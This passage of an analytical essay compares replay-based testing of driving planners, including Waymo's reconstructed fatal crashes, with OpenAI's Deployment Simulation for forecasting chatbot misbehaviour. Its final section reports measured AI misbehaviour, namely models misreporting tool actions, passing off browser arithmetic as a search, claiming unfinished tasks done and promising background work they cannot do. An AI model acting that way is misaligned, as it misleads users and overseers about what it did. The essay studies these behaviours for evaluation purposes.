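*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM vehicles in nuPlan with vehicles driven by a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real data. It can then start from pure noise and produce vehicle movements that resemble real ones.

An ordinary diffusion model would generate a vehicle's whole path at once, so the vehicle could not respond to anything that happened along the way. Peng and colleagues instead give every vehicle a separate noise level at each moment in time, with little noise for the past and the vehicle's goal and a lot for the future. The model removes the noise from the next few moments, the vehicles carry them out, and new noisy moments are added to the end of the sequence. If the planner does something unexpected, the simulator enters the test car's actual position into the scene with almost no noise,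 and the model adjusts the other vehicles' paths to it. This process repeats ten times per second.

Only some of the vehicles react. At each step, the simulator calculates how strongly each vehicle interacts with the test car:

interaction = w_d × exp(−d/d₀) + w_v × |relative speed| / (largest relative speed) + w_h × (1 − |cos Δθ|)

where d is the distance to the test car, d₀ sets how quickly the effect of distance fades, Δθ is the difference in heading, and the three w's are weights. The last term is zero for vehicles heading in the same or the opposite direction and largest for vehicles crossing at right angles. The k vehicles with the highest scores react, and the rest follow the log.

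This saves computing time and keeps the traffic realistic. The model learned from real traffic, and each small error moves a simulated vehicle into a situation slightly less like the training data, where the model makes larger errors. Having fewer vehicles depend on the model limits this drift. However, a vehicle replaying the log can't avoid a reactive vehicle that strays into its path. This seems to be rare, since collisions between other vehicles were only slightly more common than in the recording.

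Peng and colleagues compared eight seconds of simulated traffic with the recording, using a set of difficult scenarios called Test14-Hard.

| Measure | Recording | IDM | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the real spread of times to collision (×100) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Difference from real path shapes | – | 2.52 | 1.84 |
| Variety of movement | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0.0% | 4.79% |
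| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the test car | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

The learned traffic is closer to the recording than the IDM traffic on every row. This may be partly because vehicles that follow the log match it automatically, but a version in which every vehicle used the diffusion model was also closer than the IDM on all six rows. In the recording, 4% of the vehicles leave the road, but these cases are more likely errors in the tracks or the map than real departures, and the learned model has reproduced them.

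The change of traffic had a large effect on planners. These are the overall scores, out of 100, on the difficult scenarios:

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Mixed | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 |
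| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| Human drive, replayed | – | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The two PDM planners rank highest with IDM traffic, but Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF rank above them with learned traffic. On a random selection of scenarios, the scores moved in the same directions but the order of the eight planners did not change, so the choice of traffic seems to matter most where there is a lot of interaction.

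Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had been benefiting from unrealistically simple traffic. This is plausible for the PDM planners, which use the IDM themselves and so can predict IDM traffic well. But Diffusion-Planner and the new traffic are likewise both diffusion models with a similar design, and each may do well partly because the other is predictable. RasterModel is an exception to the pattern, because it is a learned planner and its score fell.

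The human drive is more convincing evidence against the IDM. It follows the original driver's path, so it should score well if the simulated traffic behaves as the real traffic did. It scored below both PDM planners with IDM traffic and above everything else with learned traffic. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the vehicles that repeat their recorded motion had already made room for the driver. Still, IDM traffic is probably unrealistic in some way if a drive that a careful human completed in reality scores 69 out of 100 in it. None of the planners drove the same scenarios on a real road, so the scores can't show how accurate the new ranking is.

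### Do simulated drivers respond to a car that leaves the log?

Researchers usually judge a traffic model by how closely its vehicles match those in the log. In the best-known test of this kind, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the model controls every vehicle, including the test car, so it never has to respond to a vehicle controlled by something else. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to respond to a vehicle it doesn't control.

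They started with nuPlan scenarios in which other vehicles were close to the recording car, and used Diffusion-Planner to generate alternative paths for that car. They discarded paths that stayed close to the recorded one, left the road, were physically impossible or caused no conflict. They checked by hand that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision in the rest. This left 2,636 scenarios. In 937 the car mainly changes its speed, in 900 it shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it takes a different direction. The car follows its new path for eight seconds while the traffic model moves the other vehicles.

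If the other road users repeat their logged movements, at least one of them collides with the car in 83.46% of scenarios. Zhang and colleagues chose these scenarios for their conflicts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in an ordinary test, but it does show that replay is unsuitable for scenarios of this kind.

The table compares six learned models. The first two columns of figures come from the usual test, in which the model controls every vehicle. The third comes from the test in which the car departs from its recorded behavior. Collisions are the average number of vehicles per scenario that hit the car and are at fault.

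| Traffic model | Average distance from the log | Collisions, model controls everything | Collisions, car leaves the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 |

Every model does respond, and the best ones avoid about 86% of the collisions that replay produces. But CATK, SMART and TrajTok have 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they control only some of the vehicles as when they control all of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training the models to imitate logs, which rarely contain a car doing something that the surrounding drivers didn't expect.

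Zhang and colleagues also conclude that realism does not guarantee reactivity. MTR is the least realistic model, measured by distance from the log, but it has far fewer collisions than CTG and nearly as few as the three most realistic models. I don't think this shows that realism and reactivity are unrelated, because those three models also have the fewest collisions.

MTR's result may also be too favorable. About 14% of its steering was physically impossible, the highest share of any model, and some of the collisions it avoided may have depended on turns that a real car couldn't make. A low collision count also doesn't establish that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Nobody knows what the real drivers would have done, so Zhang and colleagues could only check that the responses were safe, legal and physically possible. A traffic model whose drivers always get out of the way would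 do well on the safety check and would make a reckless planner look safe.

Updating a model's predictions more than once per second generally reduced collisions, because the simulated drivers responded sooner to the car's movements. For some models, very frequent updates made the results worse again because small errors accumulated.

### When the picture is wrong

Planners in nuPlan receive the positions of other vehicles as numbers. Many newer systems work directly from camera images, so the simulator also has to draw what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. Yu and colleagues used CARLA's graphics for this in DriveE2E. CARLA has a complete 3D model of each vehicle and can draw it from any side, but the images look artificial, which the paper lists as a limitation.

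The alternative is to rebuild the scene from the recorded images. A common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recording. The result looks much more like a real street as long as the viewpoint stays close to the original. But the original car may have recorded only the back of another vehicle. If the planner overtakes that vehicle, the simulated camera images should include its side and front, which the reconstruction cannot reliably show.

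In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a driving test is affected by the way the simulator draws other vehicles. They rebuilt nine scenes from Waymo's public recordings and removed all moving vehicles except one. That vehicle cut in front of the test car, approached it from the opposite direction, or stood still facing it. Each of these three behaviors had two settings for distance and speed, which made 54 runs. They used the same planner, GTRS-Dense, each time and changed only how the simulator drew the other vehicle.

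The planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs when the vehicle was reconstructed by an existing method, Street Gaussians. It avoided one in 34 runs when Zhao and colleagues replaced that vehicle with a complete one that their own system had generated from a single recorded image. The difference is 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56). In the same scenes, the planner avoided a collision in 33 and 30 runs with complete vehicles generated by two other programs, so the benefit seems to come from the vehicle being complete and not from one particular program.

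The simulator detected collisions from the vehicles' outlines on the ground, which were the same in every version, so the planner must have driven differently because the images differed. A missing or distorted car door can lead the planner to misjudge the other vehicle's position, and its next move then produces another unfamiliar view with new distortions. A tester who had only the Street Gaussians result would have blamed the planner for 42 collisions, at least 22 of which disappeared with better images.

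The cause of the remaining 20 is unclear. The other vehicle followed a set course without trying to avoid the test car, the generated vehicles may still have been unrealistic enough to mislead the planner, or the planner may have driven badly. It covered only about 17% of the route with either picture, so it drove poorly overall. The study is small, with nine scenes and one planner, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

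The errors are also likely to be worst in near-collisions, where accuracy matters most. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *RealEngine* that the quality of reconstructed vehicles drops when the viewpoint or distance changes, particularly at close range. *RealEngine* uses solid 3D models for the vehicles and reconstructs only the background from the recording.

### Should testers keep the logged traffic?

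The best argument for logged traffic is that it does not mix the planner's errors with those of a traffic model. If a planner collides with a simulated driver, either may be at fault, and improving the traffic model changes every planner's score. The nuPlan-R results support this worry, because the planners were the same in both columns and only the traffic changed. With logged traffic, the tester at least knows what the other vehicles will do and can recognise typical false alarms, such as a rear-end collision after early braking.

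Anybody with the log can also reproduce logged traffic exactly, but I think this is a weaker argument for using it than it looks. The IDM gives the same result every time from the same starting point, and a learned model can too if the testers share the model and fix its random choices. Repeating a test exactly also doesn't correct any false collisions in it.

Yu and colleagues also had practical reasons for replaying traffic. Their scenes are crowded, and a test already took 30 to 104 seconds per scenario with replayed traffic, so they judged it impractical to make everyone react. They also object that existing traffic models often imitate recorded paths rather than base behavior on what each driver could see, and that no good standard exists for deciding whether an interaction is realistic. ReactSim-Bench has since provided a partial standard, for safety and physical plausibility.

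Tests in logged traffic favour planners that imitate the original human driver, because the traffic becomes less accurate the more a planner's driving differs from the human's. A more cautious planner is hit from behind in collisions that real drivers would have avoided, while a pushy one benefits because other drivers give way as they did in the recording. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* warns of a similar effect in training, where a planner can learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to appear because it is in the log.

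That paper also compares planners trained in three kinds of traffic and then tested on the log. When the planners updated their plans once per second, the collision rate was 2.24% after training with logged traffic, 2.10% with reactive traffic and 2.00% with an equal mixture. These gaps are at most about 1.5 times the variation between runs (about 0.16 points), so they are weak evidence that a mixture is better. The pattern over time was clearer, with reactive training reducing collisions in the first second by more than 23% but logged traffic giving better results in the last two seconds of a six-second drive, possibly because the simulated drivers had drifted or become passive by then.

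Replay is probably good enough for comparing two versions of a planner that both stay close to the log. Tests of merging, crossing or overtaking depend on how people respond, so they need reactive traffic, and a tester should run the human's own drive through it first, as Peng and colleagues did. It also makes sense to run each planner in both kinds of traffic and look at the scenarios where the results disagree. Bergamini and colleagues had to watch individual failures to find out which collisions were real, and no score can yet replace this.

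## Putting driving software into reconstructed fatal crashes

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few serious crashes, so Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, built a test set entirely from such crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) took ten years of fatal crashes from one city, rebuilt them in a simulator and replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software prevented most of the crashes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the set contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid.

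### From police files to simulations

The city is Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's taxis were already operating. Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. Taking all of them meant the company couldn't pick the crashes its software handles well. But the authorities supplied records for only 92 crashes, and one of those took place on a road that had since changed too much to rebuild.

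The first collisions in the other 91 crashes involved 166 parties. The team ruled out replacing 56 of them because they weren't driving an ordinary car or light truck. Most of these were motorcyclists (29) and pedestrians (17), who could still be the other party in a simulation. The team dropped another 19 because the software had no usable map of the place or because the speed limit was above 45 mph, the maximum for Waymo's driverless service at the time. That left 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes, since both drivers qualified in some crashes.

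An outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved before each impact. Its engineers used police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' data recorders. They did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. For each crash they produced a single version of events, including the timing of any traffic lights. Waymo's simulator added the surroundings from a 3D map and imitated the range, field of view and delays of the car's sensors.

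### Making the two cars meet

Each driver had one of two roles. The *initiator* made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light or turning left in front of oncoming traffic, and the *responder* had to deal with it. These labels do not assign legal fault. When it was unclear who had run a red light, the team treated the driver they were replacing as the responder.

Simply putting the software in the human driver's place would have made many crashes disappear through timing alone. Suppose the original responder was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone and reached the junction from 200 metres away in 6.9 seconds. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so it would take 9.9 seconds, and the other car would have gone by then. The software would get credit for avoiding a crash without having reacted to anything.

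Scanlon and colleagues prevented this by aligning the two cars:

1. Remove any braking or swerving from the reconstruction, so that both vehicles continue as they were going before.
2. Find where and when their paths cross.
3. Time the software's approach so that, driving normally on an empty road, it would reach the crossing point together with the other vehicle.
4. Put the other vehicle back and start the simulation while it is still out of range of the software's sensors.

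When the initiator had run a red light, the team used an artificial green light for the alignment and then a red light for the test.

The test is closed-loop because the software could slow down, stop or steer away, but it is not reactive because the other driver never responded to the software, even if the real driver had braked or swerved.

### What the software avoided

As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 collisions without hard braking or sharp steering. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions (82%), reduced the severity of four (10%) and left three unchanged (8%).

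| Type of crash | Avoided as initiator | Avoided as responder | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the four crashes that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the path of the software's car at the last moment. The improvement varied a lot. In one case the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of a serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind, and in two the software's car was stopped at a traffic light or just pulling away from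 it.

Because the sample is small, 32 successes out of 39 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 91% even if every simulation were perfectly accurate.

### The crashes that are missing

In its announcement of the study, *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo argued that if its software consistently outperformed the human drivers in these crashes, this would help indicate the software's broader safety benefits. But all of those drivers had been in a fatal crash, so the software could hardly have had more collisions than they did.

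The problem is *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases by how they ended. Suppose every human driver runs a red light at one junction in 10,000, purely at random. A tester collects the resulting crashes and replaces each driver who ran the light with a different human. The replacements would prevent 99.99% of the crashes, even though they are exactly as safe as the original drivers. The software's perfect score as initiator has the same weakness. It shows that the software doesn't share those particular drivers' failings, but most sober people would also have stopped at the light or stayed in their lane.

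The set also leaves out any crashes that only the software would have. Let H mean that a human driver crashes in some situation and S that the software does. Then the software's crash rate relative to the human one is

P(S) / P(H) = P(S given H) + P(S and not H) / P(H)

The Chandler simulations provide evidence only about P(S given H). Across both roles, the software had a collision in 7 of 91 simulations, or about 8%, so it might still have 8 crashes for every 100 that humans have. The simulations would give the same result whether the software also had 20 crashes that humans would have avoided, making it much safer than people with a total of 28, or 100 such crashes, making it more dangerous with a total of 108.

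Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety, because driving software may fail in ways that people don't. Other drivers might also misread a driverless car's intentions or behave differently around it, which could produce new kinds of crash. Some old kinds might disappear, such as those in which a driver turned left only because they misjudged the speed of a car that was over the limit. For the missing crashes, they rely on Waymo's other methods, including hazard analysis, supervised test driving and simulations of ordinary trips. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise states that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own to decide whether the software is ready. That is a reasonable defence of the study as one test among several, but it does not justify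 reading the 82% or the 100% as the share of deaths that the software would prevent.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Selection also affects the responders, because the police have no crash file when everyone avoids a driver who runs a red light. Suppose half of all drivers are attentive and avoid a crash in 90% of such conflicts, while the other half are distracted and avoid one in 50%. Then five out of six responders in the crash files will be distracted. In Chandler, the police had reported many of the drivers as impaired, so doing better than those drivers is a low standard.

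In their follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with a simulated human who is sober and always looking at the danger. They call this reference model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo released the paper in 2022, and the engineering society SAE published its version in April 2026. NIEON works as follows:

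1. It takes over the car at the speed and position that Waymo's software had reached when the conflict began.
2. It reacts after a delay that depends on the situation. The driver starts with one expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait, and gives it up as surprising evidence accumulates. Human annotators mark when the surprising movement begins and when it has become unmistakable. A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes then converts the interval into a response time.
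3. It brakes, or brakes while swerving left or right, about as hard as people do in real emergencies. Its braking reaches a maximum of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds.

Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* that reaction times from controlled experiments don't carry over to real conflicts, because people respond at different speeds in different situations and it is often unclear when to start measuring. Both problems would affect a simpler model that gave every driver the same reaction time.

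Scanlon and colleagues excluded 23 of the 39 responder simulations: three in which the car was hit from behind and 20 in which the software avoided a collision without an urgent manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, the software avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the original risk of serious injury, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%.

Most of the difference came from reacting earlier. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when another vehicle blocks the road 30 metres ahead. A driver who brakes at 8.3 m/s² after one second has 10 metres left to slow down and hits the vehicle at about 34 mph. Braking after half a second reduces the impact speed to about 18 mph, and braking after a quarter of a second stops the car in time. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact. The result therefore depends heavily on NIEON's estimated response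 times, and Scanlon and colleagues used a single estimate for each scenario instead of a range.

The software's lead of 12 to 10 is a difference of only two crashes. The stronger evidence is that it had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six cases where at least one of them crashed. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 64. But all six cases involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of conflict.

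NIEON also benefits from everything the software did before the conflict, such as slowing down early. The comparison can't show whether an attentive human would have avoided a conflict in the other 20 cases, which account for most of the software's benefit. In one case, the software's earlier driving put NIEON at a disadvantage. The original driver had been going slightly below the speed limit and the software was driving at the limit, so NIEON started faster, failed to brake in time and had a worse crash than the original.

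A better benchmark does not entirely remove the selection problem either. All 16 conflicts come from crashes that a human failed to avoid, so they probably overrepresent situations that are hard for people. This puts a reference driver modelled on people at a disadvantage, and it leaves out conflicts that people handle easily but software might not.

Waymo has since addressed some of these gaps. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a larger programme that uses the attentive driver as part of its pass mark. The programme adds conflicts from Waymo's test driving and expert knowledge to those from human data, although other road users still start all of them. Waymo (2026) and researchers at TU Delft later introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD ("reference driver"). ReD can also model how a careful person anticipates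 a risk and avoids the conflict, so it could provide the missing comparison for the 20 cases.

### How far to trust the simulations

A car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in half a second, so a half-second error in when a car began to turn can make the difference between a crash and a near miss. Police files are rarely precise enough to rule out an error that small. When Scanlon and colleagues didn't know when a light had turned amber, they tried several possible timings. They also ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. In every case, either all the runs ended in a crash or none did. However, repeating a run tests only for randomness in the software and the simulator, not for errors in the reconstruction, which was the same in every run.

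They reply that 20 of the 32 successful responses needed no urgent manoeuvre, so the software should have had some time to spare even if the reconstruction was slightly wrong. This is persuasive for those 20 cases but much less so for the other 12, some of which the software only narrowly avoided. They also point out that reconstruction errors could have made the software's results look worse, and that it might have avoided some of the crashes it only made less severe.

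But the ease of those 20 cases also needs an explanation, since somebody died in each of them when a human was driving. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the original drivers may have been distracted. They also consider that the reconstructed paths may be inaccurate, and that the simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic. If a lorry hid the other car from the human driver but was missing from the simulation, the software had a clearer view than the human did, and its spare time would be a result of the missing evidence.

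Assuming that the other driver never reacts usually makes the test harder, because real drivers often brake before an impact, but it also makes the other car easy to predict. In one of the head-on cases, the software braked and let the oncoming car pass in front of it. A real driver who woke up at the last moment might have steered back into the software's path. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an earlier study of what would have happened if Waymo's safety drivers had not taken control, did model other people's reactions where a realistic result required it.

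Waymo's employees also designed the study, ran it in the company's simulator and wrote it up. The complete list of crashes and the use of uninformed outside engineers limit how much the company could have biased the result. *Accident Analysis & Prevention* published the study in December 2021, but another team would need Waymo's software and simulator to repeat it.

### Waymo's record on the road

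Real roads include the situations that the Chandler set leaves out, so crash rates there also count the software's own new crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rate per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

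In the Chandler simulations, the software avoided 53 of 57 intersection collisions across both roles, or 93%. This is close to the on-road figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the simulations used an early 2021 version of the software, included only fatal crashes, and put every responder into a potential collision. The on-road rate also depends on how often the cars get into such situations. Rear-end crashes showed no significant reduction on the road, which fits the simulations, where the software could do nothing about a car that hit it from behind.

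Kusano, who co-wrote the Chandler study, also led this one, so independent work is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), based on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily, and they had to judge from written reports which crashes a person would have reported. Insurance records don't require that judgment. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Di Lillo and colleagues found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes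 that driverless cars and humans have, so it needs no mileage data. It can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but the mix of crashes is consistent with the reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

Together these studies make it unlikely that the software introduces as many crashes as it prevents, at least for crashes that cause injuries. They don't confirm the comparison with NIEON, because they compare the software with ordinary human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted. Results from Chandler also may not apply elsewhere, since IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

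The evidence is still weakest for deaths, even though the simulations were of fatal crashes. According to Waymo's own figures, reported by EVwire, its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. That is 45 fewer crashes, or about three instead of 48. Fatal crashes alone are much rarer, and Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that a reliable comparison would take over 10 billion miles.

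Real crashes involving Waymo's cars could also fill part of the gap in the Chandler set. Scanlon and colleagues suggest using a reference model to judge real crashes, and Waymo has released the research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence. Outside researchers could reconstruct the Waymo crashes and replace the software with ReD to estimate how many a careful human would have avoided. This set would have the opposite selection effect to the Chandler set, because it would include only crashes that the software had failed to avoid.

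## Replaying past conversations to predict how a new chatbot will misbehave

Chatbot testers can face the same selection problem as testers who use only fatal crashes. Before it releases a model, OpenAI runs it on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This test shows whether the new model still fails where the old ones did, but not how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. It also leaves out conversations in which only the new model would misbehave.

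In June 2026 OpenAI published an alternative called Deployment Simulation, which replays ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with how the models behaved after release. The simulation usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. But for GPT-5.4, the model they tested most carefully, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

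### How the simulation works

A language model reads the conversation so far each time it replies. A tester can therefore take a conversation that somebody had with one model, cut it off after any of the user's messages, and have a different model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues call the part before the cut the *prefix*. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
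2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, have a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) label the replies. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. From here on, the forecast and the grader's instructions stay as they are.
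5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the current model to summarise a report, complained that the summary was too long, and then asked for page references. The prefix contains these three messages and the current model's two replies, and the new model writes the third reply. If the grader finds invented references in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

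A grader can judge a reply that no user has seen, so the tester can keep the mismatches that had to be discarded in the replay of news clicks. But the results then depend on the grader. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and, when checking for signs of dishonesty, let it read the tested model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

For ordinary chats the test is open-loop, meaning that the new model writes one reply and the test ends. The tester therefore doesn't have to predict what the user would have said next.

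### What order the test preserves

The prefix preserves the conversation's history. If a user has become steadily more upset over ten messages, or has asked for something forbidden in five different ways, the new model receives all of those messages. The prefix also keeps together rare conditions that occurred in the same conversation.

However, the old model wrote half of that history. The new model continues a conversation it might have handled differently from the start, so misbehavior that builds up over several of its own replies may not appear.

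The test also leaves out the user's later reactions, which are sometimes the best evidence that something went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models search real conversations for users whose mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. The model chose whole rows, and the mistake became obvious only when the user reported that all their data was gone. In another, the user waited for hours because the model had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. A grader that sees only the next reply might catch the false promise but would probably miss the error in the macro.

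Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is a good reason to keep the test short when estimating how often single replies break a rule. It is weaker evidence about harm that develops over a whole conversation, because their graders label only the last reply.

The tester draws each prefix separately, so the simulation also loses the links between conversations. A user may return the next day with the same problem, or thousands of users may ask about the same earthquake within an hour. The simulation can include some of these conversations, but it gives an average failure rate and can't show whether failures come in bursts.

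### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering, and came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The dataset excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to part of ChatGPT's traffic.

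The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern sensitive or forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The team didn't look at the real rates until the next day, so those rates can't have influenced the new forecasts. But a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

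The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
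| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' actions about three times as often as GPT-5.2. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts cover only forbidden content, so they could not have revealed this increase.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who trusted it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

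The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the scores showed no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

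The forecasts for all three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, and for GPT-5.4 the median is about 1.5 for both forecasts.

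The formal test had the same result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of flagged replies they later observed. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). This average depends heavily on a few common categories. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a later model, that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in that category. Still, registering a forecast is meant to prevent researchers from dropping a category after seeing the results.

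The comparison with Challenging Prompts was more favourable to the simulation, which had the better score in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, the team found and fixed an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation.

Williams and colleagues argue that large changes matter most. In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. But this comparison selects categories by their outcome. Using the previous rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on the categories that changed most. Before the release, the developer has only the forecast and can't know which categories those will be. The simulation forecast eight changes from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of them went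 in the predicted direction.

A developer can predict changes more accurately by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, which cancels errors that affect both equally. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for the new model, so the simulation predicted almost no change. Comparing 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would make the predicted improvement look much larger, because the simulation underestimated harassment for both models. The result of 12 out of 13 comes from comparing simulated rates.

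The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind in these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before the release. It was also common, which made it relatively easy to find. At the present scale, the audit cannot detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, although stratified sampling, which samples risky conversations more heavily and corrects for this afterwards, might help.

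### Where the errors came from

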